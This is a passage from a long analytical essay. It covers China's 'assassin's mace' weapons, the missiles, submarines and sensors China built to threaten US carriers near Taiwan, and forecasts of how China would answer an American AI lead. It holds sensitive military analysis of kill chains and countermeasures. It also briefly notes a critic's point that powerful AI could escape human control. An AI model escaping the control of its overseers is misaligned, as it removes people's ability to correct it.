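The counts are strong evidence against an ancient doctrine. If the concept had shaped Chinese strategy for centuries, it should have appeared regularly in military writing long before 1999. Johnston also noted that it is missing from Mao Zedong's major published military works. The counts are much weaker evidence against a programme, because we would expect a sudden rise in 1999 if China's leaders launched one that year, and counts of published texts can't measure what secret documents contained.

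China-US Focus concludes that the term American analysts had picked up, "assassin's mace," was "linguistic shorthand" for a variety of loosely related ideas. By then, the Pentagon had already introduced the term in its 2003 annual report on Chinese military power, kept it in every edition through 2009, and dropped it in 2010.

### What Jiang said and who reported it

The case for a secret programme depends heavily on statements attributed to Jiang, and much of the evidence that he made them comes from Hong Kong newspapers and magazines that relied on leaks.

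| Reported statement or decision | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| May 1999: Jiang tells military leaders to master a new assassin's mace quickly | *Ching Pao*, a Hong Kong magazine, March 2001 |
| August 1999: Jiang calls for "several new" assassin's maces | *PLA Daily*, the PLA's own newspaper, February 2001 |
| New Year's Eve 1999: Jiang asks the Central Military Commission for assassin's maces to defeat Taiwan | Hong Kong press, early 2001 |
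| A secret "998 Project" to develop the weapons | *Tai Yang Pao*, a Hong Kong newspaper, June 2000 |
| August 2000: Jiang refuses large budget increases and orders assassin's maces instead | *Hong Kong iMail*, August 2000 |
| "Several projects" for the weapons have official approval | The missile force's newspaper, mid-2002 |

The August 1999 call is the best documented. An official of the party's Central Committee disclosed it in *PLA Daily*, and Pillsbury points out that such an official would not normally write for a military newspaper. The May version uses almost the same words, and *Ching Pao* printed it about two weeks after the *PLA Daily* article. It may therefore be the same remark with the wrong date. Even so, Zhang's biography supports the general claim that Jiang demanded new weapons soon after the Belgrade bombing.

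The New Year's Eve speech is harder to assess. The Jamestown Foundation said in 2001 that some American officials took the reports seriously, but this shows only that those officials found them plausible.

The evidence for the 998 Project is weaker than Bruzdzinski suggests. He writes that the *PLA Daily* article verified the plan, but the words he quotes are a general call for new technology and name no project. The project's name came from a *Tai Yang Pao* report by Wen Jen, who also reported two other weapons programmes that year, the 126 Program and the December 2 Project. Bruzdzinski says the 998 Project included revising China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Fiona Cunningham told ChinaTalk that Chinese experts did argue intensely in the early 2000s about adding conditions to the pledge, but China kept it. The leak may have presented a real debate as a decision. The project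 could also be a garbled version of the 995 Plan that Kania describes, though nothing establishes a link.

Bruzdzinski's best evidence is a 2002 report in the missile force's newspaper that the Central Military Commission and the PLA's general departments had approved the "assassin's mace" projects and that units already had some of the weapons. But projects that share a label may not belong to a single secret programme. Bruzdzinski accepts that the references do not prove such a programme existed. He adds that nobody can prove it did not exist, but this is true of most alleged secret programmes and is not evidence for this one.

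### Whether the Five-Year Plan settles the dispute

Cunningham describes the assassin's maces in the December 1995 plan as "primarily missile systems", evidence that neither Pillsbury nor Johnston discussed. If she is right, planners were already using the term to direct money towards particular weapons when it barely appeared in Johnston's counts of public usage.

This supports Pillsbury's belief that Chinese leaders meant something serious by the word. Budget planners have to specify what the money is for, and conventional missiles are a much narrower category than Yang's "whatever the PLA needs".

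But governments often give spending programmes dramatic names, and a plan can use a popular phrase for its priorities without turning it into a doctrine. Cunningham's description does not show that the plan defined the term, that the missiles belonged to a separate secret programme, or that planners drew on ancient strategy. It is also unclear whether "primarily missile systems" was the plan's wording or her summary.

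PLA leaders most likely borrowed a common idiom and used it as a label for the weapons they gave priority. The label covered different things over time, with missiles prominent in 1995 and cyberattacks among the new options after 1999. If this explanation is correct, Johnston was right about the word, but Pillsbury was still right that the weapons deserved attention. American analysts would have learned more by asking which projects received money than by looking for a hidden meaning in the word.

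### Why a weaker side wants such weapons

The idea behind "assassin's mace" weapons is that a weaker state can find an expensive system its opponent cannot easily do without, then threaten it with something that costs less to build. The weaker state does not have to match the opponent's whole force. Colonel Yu Guohua, a lecturer at the PLA's National Defense University, stated the premise in an essay that Bruzdzinski quotes, writing that a strong opponent is "not strong in all things".

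Aircraft carriers are an obvious target. Dong Lu, a writer for the Chinese magazine *Naval and Merchant Ships*, is quoted on Wikipedia as arguing that a carrier's power comes from the gap between rich and poor states, and that a ballistic missile exploits the delay before defences catch up with new weapons.

China's purchases from Russia show how price affects the choice of weapons. Each Kilo submarine cost about $175 million and each *Sovremenny* destroyer about $500 million, and both could threaten an American carrier, which costs several billion dollars. China could buy nearly three submarines for the price of one destroyer, and submarines are much harder to find. The submarines therefore fit the idea of an assassin's mace much better, even though Yang's definition would exclude them.

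Purchase prices can mislead, however, because cheap weapons often miss. Suppose each shot costs *c* and has a probability *p* of disabling its target. The attacker needs 1/*p* shots on average, so disabling one target costs an average of *c*/*p*. If a missile costs a hundredth as much as a ship, it loses its price advantage when fewer than one shot in a hundred succeeds. Decoys, jamming and interceptors all lower *p*. The attacker also has to pay for the satellites, aircraft or radars that find the target, and these may cost far more than the missile.

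A weapon can be useful without being fired if it makes an opponent stay farther away or spend more on defence. But the opponent has to know about it, which conflicts with the secrecy in the old legend. According to Bruzdzinski, China's answer is to reveal some weapons for deterrence and hide others for surprise.

The weaker side can also gain from cyberattacks if it depends less on the technology it attacks. In the UCLA Burkle Center recording, Cunningham says that many in the PLA expected cyberattacks to work well against an opponent that relied more on computers than China did.

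Yu admitted that no weaker side had yet won a high-tech local war. He explained that there had been few such wars so far and that each had been unusual. That is a fair reason not to rule out a future victory, but PLA writers were still relying on a theory that recent wars had not confirmed.

The stronger side can use the same reasoning. The South China Morning Post quotes Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, on Replicator, a programme of autonomous vehicles intended to overcome China's advantage in numbers of weapons and people. In the same article Ni Lexiong, a military analyst in Shanghai, cites the war in Ukraine to warn that large weapons built without adequate defences could become "target practice for the enemy". As China acquires more expensive ships and aircraft, it gives its opponents more such targets.

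### How Chinese leaders use the expression now

Chinese leaders have applied the term to weapons less often since Jiang gave up command of the military in 2005. According to the South China Morning Post, his successor Hu Jintao rarely mentioned it, and Xi Jinping last used it for the PLA's weapons at a conference on military equipment in 2014. Xi has otherwise used it for self-reliance in supply chains and for civilian technologies such as high-speed rail and electric cars. This resembles the economic usage Johnston found before 1999. Chinese state media have still applied the term to the DF-21D anti-ship ballistic missile.

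Song Zhongping, a retired PLA instructor, told the newspaper that China had relied more on assassin's maces 20 or 30 years earlier, when its other equipment was less mature. It now puts more effort into a complete system of weapons, logistics, industry and trained people. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the older weapons remain very important to Chinese planning for a conflict with the United States, whatever Chinese leaders call them.

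It is unclear whether PLA writers apply the term "assassin's mace" to AI. The South China Morning Post distinguishes AI-equipped weapons from assassin's maces, because AI can improve many kinds of equipment, while an assassin's mace is a particular weapon for a particular weakness. Serving officers may not make the same distinction. Cunningham told ChinaTalk that she had found many articles on autonomous weapons and military AI in a set of Chinese journals, but she was discussing the American research they cited, not the terms they used.

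The original PLA texts that come closest are about computers, and treat an opponent's computers mainly as targets. In the summer of 1996, General Pan Junfeng of the Academy of Military Science wrote that China could disable American command centres by changing their data, or feed headquarters false information so that commanders made wrong decisions. In the same article, he recommended creating assassin's mace weapons.

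## How China's anti-access force works and what it did to the American advantage

In March 1996 the carrier *Independence* was about 100 miles off Taiwan's east coast, and China had almost no means of tracking it there. China has since built an anti-access force: weapons and sensors meant to keep an outside military away from a region or prevent it from operating there. Chinese writers call this counter-intervention, but Chinese doctrine has no separate campaign by that name, as Shugart (2024) explains in *Deterring the Powerful Enemy*, testimony to a US congressional commission. According to PLA texts, planners should instead expect a "powerful enemy", clearly the United States and its allies, whenever they prepare a blockade of Taiwan or a landing there.

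The same texts assume that the United States will decide whether to intervene by weighing the likely risks and losses. An anti-access force can therefore succeed without firing if it persuades American leaders that their losses in a war would be too great. If deterrence fails, the texts recommend launching a surprise attack to seize the initiative "in one blow", then ending the fighting as soon as China has what it wants.

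The parts of the force depend on each other. If missiles close American air bases in Japan, carriers have to supply more of the aircraft and come closer to Taiwan to do it. That brings them within reach of more submarines, bombers and missiles. Carriers that stay far out to sea are safer but can do less for Taiwan.

### Missiles against air bases

Air bases are easier to hit than ships because they don't move. In *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard*, a study by the American research organization RAND, Heginbotham, Nixon and colleagues (2015) calculated what it would take to close Kadena, the American base on Okinawa nearest to the Taiwan Strait. A fighter needs a clear strip about 1,500 metres long and 15 metres wide, and six to nine DF-21C missiles could crater Kadena's runways so that no such strip remained. Repair crews can fill the craters, so China would have to keep firing, but a determined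 attack might close the base for weeks.

Greater accuracy made this possible. In the 1990s, half of China's missiles would have missed their aim point by hundreds of metres or more; by 2015, the best ones had an error of five or ten metres. China also had about 1,400 conventional ballistic missiles, up from a handful in 1996, though most could not reach Japan.

In 2017 Shugart and a colleague estimated that a surprise attack could crater every runway at the major American air bases in Japan and destroy more than 200 aircraft on the ground. The attack would take about 60 DF-21s, along with shorter-range missiles. American forces can respond with interceptors, hardened shelters, faster runway repair and more airfields to spread their aircraft across. China may be working on a way to counter that dispersal. Shugart found satellite images of a Chinese missile range with mock targets shaped like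 specific American and Japanese radar planes, which suggests a warhead that could pick out one valuable aircraft.

### Submarines and cruise missiles against ships

A submarine can wait underwater for days, find a carrier with its own sonar and attack it with torpedoes or cruise missiles. China had two modern diesel submarines in 1996 and 37 in 2015, 33 of them armed with cruise missiles. Heginbotham and colleagues modelled a seven-day contest in which Chinese submarines searched for a carrier while American submarines, patrol aircraft and sonar ships hunted them. In the model, Chinese submarines got into a position to fire about ten times as often in 2010 as in 1996.

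The model assumes that the Americans lose no submarines or aircraft, and it counts chances to fire rather than hits. Its detection ranges are rough guesses. But it applies the same rules to every year, so the tenfold rise is more reliable than the result for any single year. Chinese submarines did much better in the model when they received the carrier's location once a day.

Chinese aircraft and warships also carry cruise missiles, many of which fly only a few metres above the water, so a ship's radar detects them late. In 1996 a Chinese naval strike aircraft and its missile could together reach a ship about 670 kilometres away. The RAND study expected that distance to be 1,780 kilometres in 2017. A chapter published by the Hoover Institution estimates that Chinese aircraft could now launch more than 1,400 cruise missiles a day at ships and bases up to 3,000 kilometres from the coast. That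 figure combines missiles for land and sea targets. CIMSEC's *Fighting DMO, Pt. 8* describes the YJ-83, the main anti-ship missile of China's fighters, as a smaller, shorter-range weapon that each ship or aircraft carries in small numbers.

The main American defence is Aegis, a system of radars, computers and interceptor missiles that protects a whole group of ships. The US Navy had 34 Aegis ships in 1996 and 84 in 2015. Aegis works well against a few cruise missiles at a time, so China has a reason to fire many at once from several directions.

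### Air defences, satellites and networks

China's air defences make it harder for American forces to destroy the missile launchers, radars and airfields on the mainland. In 1996 nearly all of China's long-range anti-aircraft missiles were copies of an obsolete Soviet design with a range of about 35 kilometres. By 2010 it had about 200 launchers for newer missiles, some of which could reach 200 kilometres.

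Heginbotham and colleagues studied the 39 Chinese air bases within 800 kilometres of Taiwan. In 1996 American bombers without stealth could have flown close enough to bomb 27 of them with less than a 10 percent chance of being shot down. By 2017 they could do so at only two. The stealthiest aircraft in the study could attack 33 bases in 1996 and 14 in 2017. The United States can still fire cruise missiles from outside the range of China's air defences, but it has a limited number of them.

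China can also attack the satellites and computer networks that American forces rely on when they fight far from home. The RAND study judged jamming a more worrying threat than the kind of missile China used to destroy one of its own satellites in 2007, because debris from a missile strike would endanger Chinese satellites too. It also warned that American military logistics depend on unclassified networks connected to the internet.

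That warning now looks well founded. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), says that a Chinese hacking campaign called Volt Typhoon "burrowed into U.S. critical infrastructure" in 2024 and could disrupt the American military in a conflict. According to Kania, Chinese officials reportedly acknowledged the campaign to surprised American counterparts and said it was a response to American support for Taiwan. She notes that public reports do not make clear whether China meant it as punishment, pressure or a warning.

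### The kill chain against a moving carrier

The best-known part of the force is the anti-ship ballistic missile. The first type, the DF-21D, has a range of roughly 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres. Because its crew is so far from the target, the missile depends on a long kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it and checking the result. American forces can disrupt the chain by breaking any one of these steps.

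China first has to find the carrier somewhere in more than 7 million square kilometres of sea. A radar in central China bounces radio waves off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, to detect ships far beyond the horizon. It covers a huge area but locates ships imprecisely. For a ship 700 kilometres south-east of Taiwan, Heginbotham and colleagues put the median error at 22 to 105 kilometres, depending on the state of the ionosphere. American ships can jam the radar. They can also try to keep a constant distance from it, because it picks out ships by their movement towards or away from it. Tomahawk cruise missiles could destroy the radar, but an attack so deep inside China would probably need the US president's approval.

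Next, China has to establish that the ship is a carrier. The radar cannot identify a ship from its echo alone, though it may detect aircraft taking off. Groups of satellites can locate a ship by its radio and radar signals, and imaging satellites can then photograph it. The imaging satellites that China had in 2010 could typically photograph a given ship every 6.9 days on their own, or every 4 hours if another sensor tracked it continuously. The forecast for 2017 was every 2.9 days and every 2.6 hours. China has since launched many more reconnaissance satellites than the RAND study assumed, so the gaps are probably shorter now. A carrier group can respond by switching off its radars and radios, dazzling the satellites' cameras, or sailing fast to the east or west, since the satellites mostly travel north and south.

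Analysts then have to process the picture, pass the ship's position to a missile unit and get permission to fire, all while the carrier keeps moving. Jamming and frequent course changes make its last known position less useful.

As the missile comes down, its radar or infrared seeker has to find the carrier and steer the warhead towards it. The Americans can fire interceptors, jam the seeker, block its view with clouds of material, or use decoys that imitate a group of ships. Finally, China has to find out whether the missile hit anything. If the next satellite picture is hours away, China may not know whether to fire again.

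Some of these countermeasures, such as keeping a carrier's aircraft on deck and its radars off, make the carrier harder to find but much less useful for defending Taiwan.

### A worked example

Suppose China knows exactly where a carrier is. It takes 15 minutes to launch a missile, and the missile flies for another 15. A ship at 30 knots travels about 56 kilometres an hour, so by the time the missile arrives, the carrier could be up to 28 kilometres away in any direction. If *v* is the ship's speed and *t* the time since the last fix, the area it could be in is

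*A* = π(*vt*)²

which here is about 2,400 square kilometres, nearly the size of Luxembourg.

Published estimates quoted in the RAND study suggest that a DF-21D could find and reach a ship within 25 to 40 kilometres of its aim point. At 40 kilometres, the missile would cover the whole area the carrier could reach before it arrived. At 25 kilometres, it would cover about four fifths of that area, and the carrier would have to sail almost straight at full speed to escape. Speed alone doesn't protect a carrier if China knows its exact position and fires within 15 minutes.

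The area where the carrier could be grows with the square of the time since the satellite picture was taken. If processing the picture takes two hours, followed by the same half hour for launch and flight, the carrier could be up to 139 kilometres from where it was photographed. That gives an area of about 60,000 square kilometres, more than one and a half times the size of Taiwan.

In practice the first fix is also wrong. Heginbotham and colleagues combined the radar's error with about 25 kilometres for the ship's movement in half an hour. That gives a total error of about 33 kilometres in the best case for China and 108 in the worst. If the errors follow a bell curve in every direction, the chance that the ship is within reach of one missile aimed at its expected position is

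*P* = 1 − 2^(−(*R*/*E*)²)

where *R* is the missile's reach and *E* the typical error. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 percent. When the reach is only half the error, it falls to 16 percent.

Aiming more missiles at the same point would not help, because they would all miss a ship that was out of reach, so China would have to spread them out. The table shows how many missiles China would need for an 80 percent chance of at least one hit, as calculated in the RAND study. The columns show how likely a missile is to hit a carrier within its reach, after allowing for breakdowns and American defences.

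| Missile's reach divided by location error | 20% chance of a hit | 60% chance of a hit | 100% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | More than 100 | More than 100 | 49 |
| 0.5 | More than 100 | 33 | 13 |
| 1 | 31 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

American forces gain most by making the carrier harder to locate. If they double the location error from a starting ratio of 1, China needs 33 missiles instead of eight at a 60 percent chance of a hit. Shooting down missiles also helps. If defences cut the chance of a hit to 20 percent, China needs 31 missiles instead of eight.

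Heginbotham and colleagues concluded that the DF-21D missile was probably not the "one-shot, one-kill" weapon described in popular accounts, and that submarines were the more certain threat. They thought China was unlikely to build more than 100 or, at most, 200 of the missiles, so it might not want to fire dozens at an uncertain target.

### RAND's scorecard

The missile calculation was part of a much broader comparison by Heginbotham and colleagues, who judged the two militaries in ten areas for 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017 (a forecast). For each year they considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, about 160 kilometres from the mainland, and a fight over the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, about 940 kilometres away. They used only public information, and their judgements mostly cover the first three weeks of a war. A side had the "advantage" if it could achieve its main aims in time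 to matter while the other side would struggle to do so.

These are the results for Taiwan in the five areas that bear most directly on carriers and aircraft.

| Area | 1996 | 2003 | 2010 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese attacks on US air bases | Major US advantage | Major US advantage | Rough parity | Chinese advantage |
| Control of the air | Major US advantage | US advantage | US advantage | Rough parity |
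| US flights into Chinese airspace | US advantage | Rough parity | Rough parity | Rough parity |
| US attacks on Chinese air bases | Rough parity | Major US advantage | US advantage | US advantage |
| Chinese attacks on US ships | Major US advantage | US advantage | Rough parity | Chinese advantage |

The United States also improved, and by 2017 it could attack Chinese air bases more effectively than in 1996. Guided bombs and missiles increased how long it could keep those bases closed in the first week of a war from an average of about eight hours to between two and three days. Even in 2017, American submarines alone could have sunk almost 40 percent of China's amphibious ships in seven days.

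According to the study, China would need an advantage in nearly all of the areas at once to take Taiwan, while the United States could defend the island with an advantage in only a few. A Chinese advantage in two areas would therefore not be enough. RAND's *China's Military Modernization Increasingly Challenges U.S. Defense Capabilities in Asia* (2015), a summary for the press, said that the United States would probably still win a long war, but that the war could cost far more and last much longer than it would have ten years earlier.

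The United States did better near the Spratly Islands than near Taiwan in almost every comparison, because most Chinese fighters and diesel submarines could not operate that far from China for long. Stars and Stripes' *US needs more subs, fewer carriers to combat Chinese military growth* reports the study's conclusion that carriers would be at significant risk in a 2017 war over Taiwan and at less risk near the Spratlys. China had cancelled much of the American advantage near its own coast, though it had not matched American power overall.

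### How the balance has changed since 2015

China's missile force is now larger than RAND assumed. Shugart compares Pentagon estimates from 2018 and 2023, in which China's medium-range ballistic missiles, including the DF-21D, rose from 300 to 1,000 and its intermediate-range missiles rose from 30 to 500. The intermediate-range missiles are mainly DF-26s, which can hit ships or land targets and can reach parts of the Philippine Sea that American planners had considered fairly safe. General James Adams, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that China added another 50 DF-26s in 2025, for a total of 550 (Washington Times, 2026).

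The larger stock weakens one of the study's main reasons for doubting the anti-ship ballistic missile. A salvo of 33 would have used a large part of a force of 100 or 200, but China could now fire several. Shugart expects it to aim such missiles at smaller warships and supply ships as well as carriers. Some missiles may not be available for this, because China would also want them for attacking air bases and some of the DF-26s may carry nuclear warheads. Having more missiles also does not help China locate a ship more accurately.

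The Pentagon's 2025 report says that Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China and, in large enough numbers, could "seriously challenge and disrupt" American forces in the region. It also says that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, which is a goal for the PLA's capability and not evidence of a decision to attack. According to the report, the PLA still views itself as weaker than the American military and sees its nuclear buildup partly as a way to offset American advantages.

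Analysts disagree about how much the United States could still do. *Target Taiwan* (2025), published by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that damaged airfields and vulnerable carriers would leave most of the fighting to submarines. These could hurt the Chinese navy, it argues, but probably lack the firepower to decide the war. RAND was less pessimistic, and part of the disagreement is about how many losses an invasion could absorb. RAND estimated that losing 40 percent of the ships would wreck a landing force's organization, but nobody has fought a comparable landing in modern times.

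### How long the American advantage lasted

The United States gradually lost its easy superiority near Taiwan. The table shows when China acquired the parts it needed to threaten a carrier from a distance, with dates from Heginbotham and colleagues.

| Capability | Date | Years after March 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| First long-lasting military imaging satellite | 2000 | 4 |
| Submarines with cruise missiles that reach 200 km | From 2005 | 9 |
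| First radar satellite, which can see through cloud | 2006 | 10 |
| Over-the-horizon radar | 2007 | 11 |
| First satellites that locate ships by their signals | 2010 | 14 |
| Anti-ship ballistic missile in early service | By January 2011 | Nearly 15 |

The radar's date is uncertain because the study gives 2007 in one place as the year China deployed it and in another as the year construction began. The last date may also make the DF-21D seem a greater early threat than it was, since some reports suggest that China had only about six in the field at the end of 2014.

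Submarines posed the first serious danger to a carrier near Taiwan, about nine years after the crisis. By RAND's judgement, China reached rough parity in attacks on American ships about 14 years after the crisis and gained an advantage after about 21. Fourteen years is the best single figure for how long the United States could expect to send carriers near Taiwan as it had in 1996. The American advantage lasted longer farther from China and in a long war.

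The length of that period depended on American choices as well as Chinese ones. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent much of the increase in its military budget on wars in the Middle East, and for years it gave low priority to new anti-ship missiles. If it had spent more on anti-ship weapons and on defending its Pacific bases, China would probably have needed longer to catch up.

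### The crisis of August 2022 and later exercises

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China again responded to a political visit by firing missiles. From 4 August it held live-fire exercises in zones on all sides of the island, whereas in March 1996 its missile zones had been off two ports and its main exercises had stayed on its own side of the strait. Taiwan's government counted 11 ballistic missiles and Japan's counted nine, compared with four in March 1996. According to Japan, four probably flew over Taiwan and five landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone.

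The United States did less than in 1996. The carrier *Ronald Reagan* was already in the Philippine Sea, and the White House said it would stay longer. The government also postponed a routine intercontinental missile test. On 28 August it sent two cruisers through the Taiwan Strait, which the carriers had avoided in 1996.

The most telling difference is that in 2022 China fired missiles over Taiwan with an American carrier in the region. The missiles it apparently did not fire in March 1996 would also have crossed the island. If China held back in 1996 because it feared the American carriers, that fear had weakened by 2022. Otherwise, the comparison is weak evidence of how much China feared them in either year.

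The American response was smaller in 2022 than in 1996. The risk to ships was surely greater by then, but the public record does not show how much it counted in the decision. The circumstances also differed. In 1996 American officials wanted to repair their credibility, whereas in 2022 a carrier was already nearby, Pelosi's visit had itself shown support for Taiwan, and the government wanted to calm the crisis.

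Kania suggests that the 2022 exercises may have shown China that military pressure can work as retaliation, and she says such pressure has become more prominent since. According to the Pentagon, the PLA used its 2024 exercises to practice striking American forces in the Pacific and blocking access to key ports. In 1996, American and Taiwanese intelligence judged that China could not blockade Taiwan.

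At the end of December 2025 the PLA held two more days of exercises off Taiwan, days after the United States announced an arms package for the island. Relations between the United States and China seem to have suffered less than in 1996. Deseret News (2026) reported soon afterwards that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping still expected to meet several times in 2026. The United States has also begun to deploy land-based missiles that can strike ships, as China does. In 2024 it placed anti-ship and mid-range missile systems in the Philippines, and China objected.

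Such exercises are harder to interpret than those of 1996, when the PLA was plainly too weak to invade. Gunness and Saunders expect a future warning to come later and be less clear, because the PLA now has many more options. American leaders would also have to decide sooner whether to move their forces, and moving them has become more dangerous.

### What remains untested

China has never fired an anti-ship ballistic missile in combat. As of early 2013 it had tested the DF-21D repeatedly over land but not against a target at sea. Later tests may have gone further, but a test does not reproduce a carrier group that is jamming, using decoys and shooting back. On the American side, Heginbotham and colleagues described the value of Aegis against these missiles as "mostly unknown".

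It is also unclear how well the PLA could run the whole system in a war. It has not fought a major one since 1979. The kill chain requires the people who operate satellites, radars and missiles to share information within minutes, but Kania, drawing on Fiona Cunningham's research, finds little evidence of a structure for coordinating China's strategic weapons. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson 2025) lists widespread removals of senior PLA officers and the sinking of a naval vessel at its pier among the Pentagon's findings. These two findings are reasons not to judge the force only by the number of its weapons, though they don't show that the missiles would fail.

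Computer models cannot settle who would win a war over Taiwan. A 2022 Brookings paper tested different assumptions about submarines, missile defences and command networks. One plausible set led to a Chinese victory, and an equally plausible set led to a Chinese defeat. This problem affects RAND's scorecard less when it is used to compare years, because RAND applied the same method to each. The scorecard is good evidence that the American advantage near Taiwan shrank after 1996, but much weaker evidence about who would win a war there now.

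## The main forecasts of how China would answer an American AI lead

China took about 14 years to end the easy superiority that the United States had near Taiwan in 1996. It might react differently to an AI lead (an advantage over a rival state in AI capability or in the military use of AI). Some writers think a large enough American lead would settle the contest. Others expect China to be careful for a while and work hard to erase the lead, roughly as the usual account says it did after 1996. Still others fear that China would turn to sabotage or force before the lead was complete.

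Most of these writers are arguing about American policy, mainly whether to sell China advanced chips and how fast to build AI. They often mention what they expect China to do only as a warning or an aside, and some of their arguments need an extra step to become forecasts.

### A lead that settles the contest

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that a lead could be decisive. He wrote it in January 2025, after models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American ones in some respects at lower cost. Amodei predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected both countries to have such AI if China could get that many chips, and only the United States and its allies to have it, at least for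 a time, if China could not.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, describes the military result. A state with this kind of AI would control a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and an opponent without one would be like mice at war with humans. Together the two essays rest on five premises:

1. Powerful AI will decide wars. It could coordinate enormous swarms of armed drones, break into almost any computer system and improve military strategy.
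2. A state can defend itself against such AI only with AI of comparable power.
3. A lead can widen by itself, because each generation of AI helps to design the next.
4. China cannot build powerful AI without huge numbers of advanced chips, and it is several years behind in making them.
5. The decisive period will probably fall within those years, so export controls can keep China from catching up in time.

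Amodei says only that a temporary lead might become a durable one, and he expects China to respond. In a footnote to the 2026 essay he calls the Chinese "determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another", and in another he says that controls can gain no more than a few years. He therefore expects China to keep competing but to respond too late, and his case depends heavily on when the decisive period falls.

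China's nuclear weapons are an obvious obstacle. In 1996 General Xiong Guangkai counted on the threat to Los Angeles to deter Americans from fighting for Taipei. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably protect a state from a rival with powerful AI. The rival might use AI to find the state's missile submarines, manipulate the people who run its nuclear forces, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He admits that all of this may prove infeasible. He is writing about democracies threatened by an autocracy, but the same reasoning would apply to China if the United States had the lead.

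Amodei says very little about Taiwan. The DeepSeek essay does not mention it. *The Adolescence of Technology* says that autonomous weapons would probably be key to defending the island, and it lists Taiwan among the democracies that need help, which for Taiwan means help against cyberattacks. Neither remark is a forecast that an AI lead would stop China from attacking, so attributing that forecast to Amodei requires an extra inference.

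By September 2026 Amodei wanted to use some of the American lead to give safety work time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and asks democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. But according to Stefan Bauschard's critique of the essay, *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei would let American companies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that a Chinese lead would put China in a position to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

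In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety and keep its export controls. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), summarizes the essay's answer to readers who worry about China: the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and it has other ways to slow China down. This is an argument for protecting the American lead while using up some of it, not a prediction that China would back down.

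A 2026 paper by Anthropic on two scenarios for 2028 argues along the same lines. It says that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from the export controls that Amodei recommends.)

Chris Brose, the president of the American defence company Anduril, is more certain that a lead could be permanent. *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column by Thiessen (2026), quotes him from a podcast as saying that AI can keep improving so fast that if you fall behind, "it's impossible for you to ever catch up". Thiessen contrasts this with the Cold War, when the United States could have caught up by building more missiles if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead. Brose is warning that the United States could lose this race, and in the quoted remarks he does not mention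 Taiwan or say what China would do if it were behind.

His argument works equally well in reverse, implying that an American lead would leave China behind for good. But the argument only rules out catching up in AI. China countered American carriers by building missiles and submarines that put them at risk, not by building an equal fleet. To rule out a response of that kind, the forecast needs Amodei's premise that only comparable AI can defend against powerful AI. That premise is much harder to establish than the claim that the leader will stay ahead.

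In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Beijing was interested in discussing limits on AI because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This is weak evidence that China would defer to an American lead. The talks were about keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups, which China has its own reasons to want, and agreeing to talk is a much smaller step than giving up a military plan.

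### Restraint followed by a counter-effort

The forecast closest to the usual account of 1996 is the one that AI writers are least likely to state outright. Its best theoretical support is Fiona Cunningham's theory that a government which finds itself short of bargaining power in a crisis looks for the quickest credible remedy. Nothing in the theory requires the stronger side's advantage to consist of ships and aircraft. Extended to AI, the forecast needs four premises:

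1. The lead would make China more cautious at first, because China would expect to do worse in a war.
2. Chinese leaders would treat the lead as a weakness they had to repair.
3. The United States would need years to turn better AI into usable military power.
4. In that time China could catch up in AI or find other weapons that reduced the lead's value, and the United States could not prevent it.

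Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, makes a good case that better AI would take time to become military power. He asks what the United States would be leading in, since one country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has put AI into more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, so it has to be large enough to defeat countermeasures, work outside a benchmark and last beyond the rival's next release. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy, trained units and supply lines, which a better model does not provide by itself.

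Bauschard also objects that Amodei warns AI could escape human control but, when discussing China, assumes the same systems will keep obeying governments. He asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI powerful enough to make factories and armies unimportant, an objection that applies to any forecast of lasting American dominance.

The main reply to Bauschard is that computing power might supply much of what a better model lacks. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and regards this, more than a few months' lead in research, as its real advantage. More computing power allows more AI researchers to run more experiments at once, and allows more AI workers across the economy and, if necessary, in the military. On this argument, the American advantage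 would turn into practical power faster as AI improved. Parrack also says the argument might fail if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, or if the export controls broke down.

*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats the outcome as more open. It describes ways that either Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as artificial general intelligence (AGI) develops. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The report supports the view that AI capability and national power are different things, but it doesn't show that China would use the gap between them to successfully counter an American lead.

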